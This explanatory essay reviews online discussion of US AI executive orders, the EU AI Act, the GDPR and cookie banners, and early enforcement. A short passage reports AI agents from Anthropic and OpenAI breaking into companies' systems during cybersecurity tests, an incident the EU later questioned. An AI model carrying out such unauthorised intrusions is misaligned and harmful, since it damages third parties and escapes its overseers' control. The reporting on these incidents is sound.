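The submission about the revocation had a title about AI but linked to the full list of revoked orders, which one commenter complained about. People discussed other orders on the list, especially one against private prisons. Only two comments dealt with the AI order. One called it large and full of nuances, and the other asked whether identity checks on foreigners who train AI models on American cloud services were "no longer a thing".

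Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs and to make sure that foreign resellers checked who their customers were. The revocation removed those instructions, but it did not cover the earlier order they built on, which dealt with identity checks and was issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

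Six months later, *US AI Action Plan*, a thread about the Trump administration's own AI strategy, got 420 points and 555 comments.

The main loss from the revocation was the reporting rule. In *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, Davalos and Seddiq (2025) described the end of the safety and transparency requirements on developers. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) expected the new administration to care less about safeguards and more about speeding up AI development.

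Federal agencies had already finished most of their reports and recommendations under the order. A software industry lobbyist said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that these would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, had a separate legal basis, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. It survived and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

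Trump signed a replacement order on 23 January 2025. It required officials to review agencies' actions under the Biden order and suspend or revoke any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Alondra Nelson, who had led science policy in Biden's White House, told Fortune (2025) that this was "backward looking" because agencies would be reviewing programmes that were already helping people.

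### Later orders, similar arguments

With the federal rule gone, state laws mattered more. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, and a thread about it got 26 points and 47 comments. This time the critics included people defending regulation. Several mocked Republicans for abandoning states' rights, and one called the order "obviously null and void" wherever a state law applied. Another commenter impatiently told people to read the order, explaining that Trump wasn't claiming to override state laws himself but had told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

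Both had a point, since Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) confirms that only Congress can override state law in this way and that the order works through other means. Few commenters supported the order, but one who didn't seem to like Trump much thought that fifty different sets of AI rules would be "totally stupid".

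In 2023, people accused AI companies of using the government to impose regulation on their rivals. Later, a commenter accused technology executives of donating money and visiting the White House to escape regulation. Both accusations can be true, since a company may welcome a federal rule that it can easily meet and still fight fifty state laws that it would struggle to meet.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 brought the argument close to where it had started. It followed the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Mythos that are very good at finding security flaws. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary way for developers to deal with the government before releasing an advanced model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Companies don't have to share information about their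 latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In that respect Trump's order is weaker than Biden's, which made reports compulsory.

The thread got 227 points. One commenter asked whether the order was a return to the spirit of Biden's policy, and another called it a reasonable response to Mythos that also made "a bigger moat for incumbents". One person thought even a voluntary review was an attack on free speech, comparing it to encouraging authors to show their books to the government first. Someone else predicted that voluntary reviews would lead to a ban on open and Chinese models. Another comment quoted the clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats that clause as the most important in the order,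 but argues that the same section provides the framework for a mandatory system.

Commenters distrusted the president's motives more than they had in the 2023 threads. One expected Trump to use the reviews to pressure AI companies into spreading propaganda or spying on people. When others objected that an executive order can't bind private companies, someone listed ways an administration could punish a company that refused: cutting off federal contracts, prosecuting it for unrelated offences, denying it tariff exemptions, or labelling it a supply-chain risk, which would scare away other federal contractors. The Pentagon gave Anthropic that label, and the two have fought over it in court.

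## Did commenters think AI regulation could work?

Many commenters doubted that AI regulation could work. Some argued that governments can't control software that anyone can copy, and others that rules would only drive developers abroad. Both groups tended to overlook that the AI Act mostly regulates companies that sell or use AI in Europe, which are much easier to find than a downloaded file. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, was better evidence for the sceptics, because it raised companies' costs and many websites evaded it for years. It is too early to say whether the AI Act works, since the Commission has only been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 and doesn't seem to have fined anyone yet.

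### Can anyone contain AI?

In the main thread on the Biden order, a commenter argued that technology always gets cheaper and that nobody can regulate information. The US government once treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. People respond to gun restrictions, the commenter wrote, by buying kits and then by printing the parts, and the designs are now free to download. The commenter concluded that controlling AI tightly would take more and more surveillance. A commenter in *EU rules ask tech giants to publicly track how, when AI models*, a July 2025 thread with 56 points, thought it was already too late because people could download models about as good as GPT-4, which was enough to do "basically anything".

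US export controls on encryption are a good example of regulation that failed. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP got around them by printing its source code as a book, which people abroad scanned back into a computer. The US dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

A leading AI model is harder to spread. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on a cheap drive, but running the uncompressed model takes at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and training a rival costs far more. Governments can monitor the few companies that train such models even if they can't track every copy. GPT-4's level of capability also turned out to be far below the limit, and the models that alarmed regulators in 2026 were much more capable.

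Most of the AI Act doesn't depend on containment. Its newest ban, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, took effect this month and covers AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Someone with a downloaded image generator can still make these images at home, but a company can no longer legally sell a "nudifying" app in the EU. The July commenter compared AI rules to drug bans, which haven't ended the drug problem, but pharmacies do follow drug laws, and most of the Act is aimed at comparable businesses in AI. The containment argument is much stronger for deliberate crime, since documentation requirements won't stop anyone who wants a model to help with malware.

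### Would developers go elsewhere?

Another commenter on the Biden order predicted that AI companies would move their research abroad. The commenter said the developers of the security tool OpenSSH had done the same, moving to Canada to escape the encryption rules. This is roughly right, since OpenBSD, the project behind OpenSSH, is based in Canada and kept its cryptographic work out of the United States because of those rules.

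But the AI Act depends on where people sell the software, while the encryption rules depended on where they wrote it. The Act covers companies outside the EU if they offer AI in the EU or if someone there uses the output, as Gao (2026) explained in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A French developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers.

Commenters in the July thread argued about whether those customers would care. One asked why anyone would develop AI in the EU at all. Another answered that a model built to EU rules from the start would appeal to companies launching products there. A third thought that people wanted good models, whether or not the EU approved of them, and would use a VPN to reach them. This commenter asked whether anyone would buy a three-year-old car as new. Someone replied that they wouldn't buy the new car either if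 they couldn't legally drive it. The reply is convincing for businesses, since a bank can't expect to run its loan decisions through a VPN undetected, but less so for private users, who have less to fear.

The code of practice for general-purpose models offers some evidence on whether foreign companies will comply with the Act. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign are still bound by the Act if they offer models in the EU, and must show compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.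 So most of the big American companies chose to cooperate, while the prediction that other countries would ignore the rules looks more accurate for China.

Europe lags behind in AI, and did before the Act existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty months before the Act entered into force. In *European Commission plans "digital omnibus" package to simplify its tech laws*, a November 2025 thread, commenters blamed the lag on expensive electricity, a lack of ambition and American investors who buy up promising European companies. One complained that nobody who blamed regulation could name the rule that had stopped them. The Act could still widen the gap. Another commenter would have welcomed that, and compared getting AI companies to leave with getting rid of toxic waste.

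### Meta's refusal and the open-weight problem

Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code because "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). In a thread on the announcement, one commenter's first thought was that if Meta disliked the code, it must be exactly what Europe needed, but they admitted this was stupid because they had no idea what the code said. Another was surprised by how many people were siding with Europe "blindly", then admitted to assuming by default that European rules would be badly designed.

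One commenter quoted a copyright passage that would require developers to reduce the risk that other companies' products, built on their models, reproduce protected works. The commenter objected that this would be very hard for open-source developers, who don't control what people build with their models. Another commenter thought these developers could simply add a condition to the licence.

The quoted passage came from a law firm's summary of a November 2024 draft. The final code handles the problem better. Developers must still take reasonable technical steps to stop a model from copying its training material. Those with ordinary licences must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, but open-source developers only have to warn users in the documentation. The kind of licence condition the commenter suggested could have stopped a model from counting as open source.

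In the earlier July thread, a commenter raised a similar question about safety. According to the article, developers would have to track what went wrong with their models, and the commenter asked how they could do this for an open-weight model when they don't know who is using it. One person suggested, perhaps sarcastically, banning such models. Others thought whoever runs the model should be responsible for the tracking.

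The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so most open-weight developers can ignore it. The code doesn't require developers to watch every output. The open-weight developers it does cover can look for serious incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. They will miss some incidents that a company running its own chatbot would notice.

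### Regulating uses instead of research

In a follow-up thread on the Biden order, a commenter said repeatedly that governments should regulate AI applications and leave fundamental research alone. People in the main thread had suggested such rules. One wanted to ban some kinds of automation, such as automated decisions on insurance claims. Another accepted that machines, like people, make mistakes, but objected that the victims often had nobody to appeal to. This commenter proposed compulsory compensation, expecting insurers and banks to fix their systems once errors cost them money.

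The EU already had some of this. Under the GDPR, people can contest a fully automated decision that seriously affects them and ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. People can also claim compensation when a company harms them by breaking the GDPR. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, new liability rules will let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software without proving that the maker was careless. These rules won't help someone who loses a job offer because of a faulty CV filter. The Commission proposed a separate law to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

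The AI Act is also closer to this position than its critics often assumed. Most of its duties depend on how people use a system, and it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

One reply in the follow-up thread made a good case for regulating the models too. It proposed setting standards for the few companies that make them and holding those companies liable. This would protect the many firms that build applications when a model they had rented caused harm. Without that protection, only companies that could afford the lawsuits would risk building anything.

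Rules on how AI is used also miss harm that a model does before any customer is involved. In 2023, one commenter thought regulators were "jumping the gun" because AI agents got stuck in loops and had less agency than an amoeba. According to Foo (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI reported an attack by one of its own agents. The Biden order had named automated cyberattacks and evasion of human control as dangers, and these incidents showed that both were real, although the order's reporting rule might not have prevented the break-ins.

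### Cookie banners and the GDPR

Critics of the AI Act often brought up cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. They blamed the EU's privacy law for the banners and asked why anyone should trust the EU to regulate AI.

Cookie banners come from two laws. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Since 2009 the ePrivacy Directive has required consent for most cookies, except those a site needs to work, such as one that remembers a shopping basket. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers personal data however a company collects it. It tightened the standard for consent and introduced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

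Commenters often confused the GDPR with the EU's cookie rules. In a November 2025 thread, one commenter told another to read the GDPR because it "literally doesn't talk about cookies". The other had read it and quoted the passage that mentions cookies, which lists them only as one example of data that can identify people. Others insisted that a site needed a banner to remember a visitor's language, but EU privacy regulators had said in 2012 that it generally doesn't if the visitor chose the language.

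Defenders of the GDPR blamed companies for making the banners annoying on purpose, and there is good evidence for this. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites and found that fewer than 12% of the banners met basic legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so websites had a clear motive to make refusing harder.

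The critics' best answer was that lawmakers should have foreseen this. Regulators were also slow to act. In January 2022, more than three years after the GDPR took effect, France's privacy authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because both made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google added a "reject all" button that spring.

Economists have found larger effects than the banners:

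- Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.
- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect. They mostly dropped smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The number of suppliers recovered within months.
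- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that after two years European firms were storing 26% less data than similar American ones.

These results support people who expected the AI Act to favour large companies. But they are mainly estimates of costs and don't measure the value of privacy. Storing less data was one aim of the GDPR, and some of the lost apps may have had little value.

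One commenter in the Meta thread, who had dealt with the GDPR at work, said consultants had sold start-ups needlessly strict policies and lawyers at large companies had blocked deals because they weren't sure what the law allowed. The commenter said the rules took about four years to settle into something sensible. The AI Act is now at a similar early stage, with guidance and standards still missing.

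### Correction or surrender?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen parts of the GDPR, the cookie rules and the AI Act. A thread about the proposal got 975 points, though much of the discussion was about cookies.

Some commenters saw the change as an overdue correction. One wrote that the EU had finally admitted its mistake, and another was glad there would be fewer banners. Others thought the EU was giving in to industry. One argued that companies had made the banners unbearable to get this result, and that Europeans and small businesses would suffer for it. Another objected to making it easier for companies to share anonymised data, because people can often be identified from it. Somebody who worked in data privacy found the AI changes "worrisome". At least one person saw no U-turn and called the article propaganda.

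Commenters discussed AI more in the thread on the leaked plan, nine days earlier. One thought it was silly to blame the GDPR for Europe's weakness, since American companies had launched their AI products under the same law. Another said European companies could hardly send customer data to data centres overseas. That was exaggerated, since the EU allowed transfers to American companies that had joined an approved privacy scheme. People also argued over a plan to let AI companies train on sensitive data. One asked what kind of AI needs to know someone's religion or ethnicity. Another pointed out that sickle-cell disease is more common among Black people, so a medical system might do worse without data on ethnicity.

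The AI changes became law first; the changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules were in a separate bill. Parliament approved the AI changes on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, the law's main effect, officially in part because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated this October, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. So lawmakers had a practical reason for the delay, regardless of what industry wanted.

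Many critics of the Act weren't satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. The same law added the ban on nudifying apps, so it is hard to call it a surrender. But because of the delay, the Act won't require anyone to test hiring software for bias until December 2027.

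### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's bans already apply, as do its duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. For image generators and similar systems that were already on sale, companies had until 2 December to add marks to the output that software can detect.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models, restrict market access, and fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports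 that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received a request.

Commenters in the Meta thread doubted that officials could do this work. One wrote that anyone qualified to regulate the industry would be working in it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has over 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. More than 40 of them work on safety, and most of those have technical backgrounds. The office therefore has some technical expertise, but only about one safety specialist for each company that got a request.

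The July incidents were an early test. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, Foo reported. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, gave a conflicting account, complaining that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack from a company blog post, according to Gao. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

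National authorities, which will do much of the enforcement work once the high-risk duties apply, have been slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their main contact for AI enforcement was, Gao wrote.

One commenter in the July 2025 thread accused the EU of fining foreign technology companies because it had none of its own to tax. The EU does fine large technology companies heavily under other laws, including billions of euros in one week of July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but there is no sign so far of a fine under the AI Act. In November, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and start testing models and issuing fines. Uuk reported that they also warned that the strictest duties rely on what companies say about themselves, and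 that they wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company had used.
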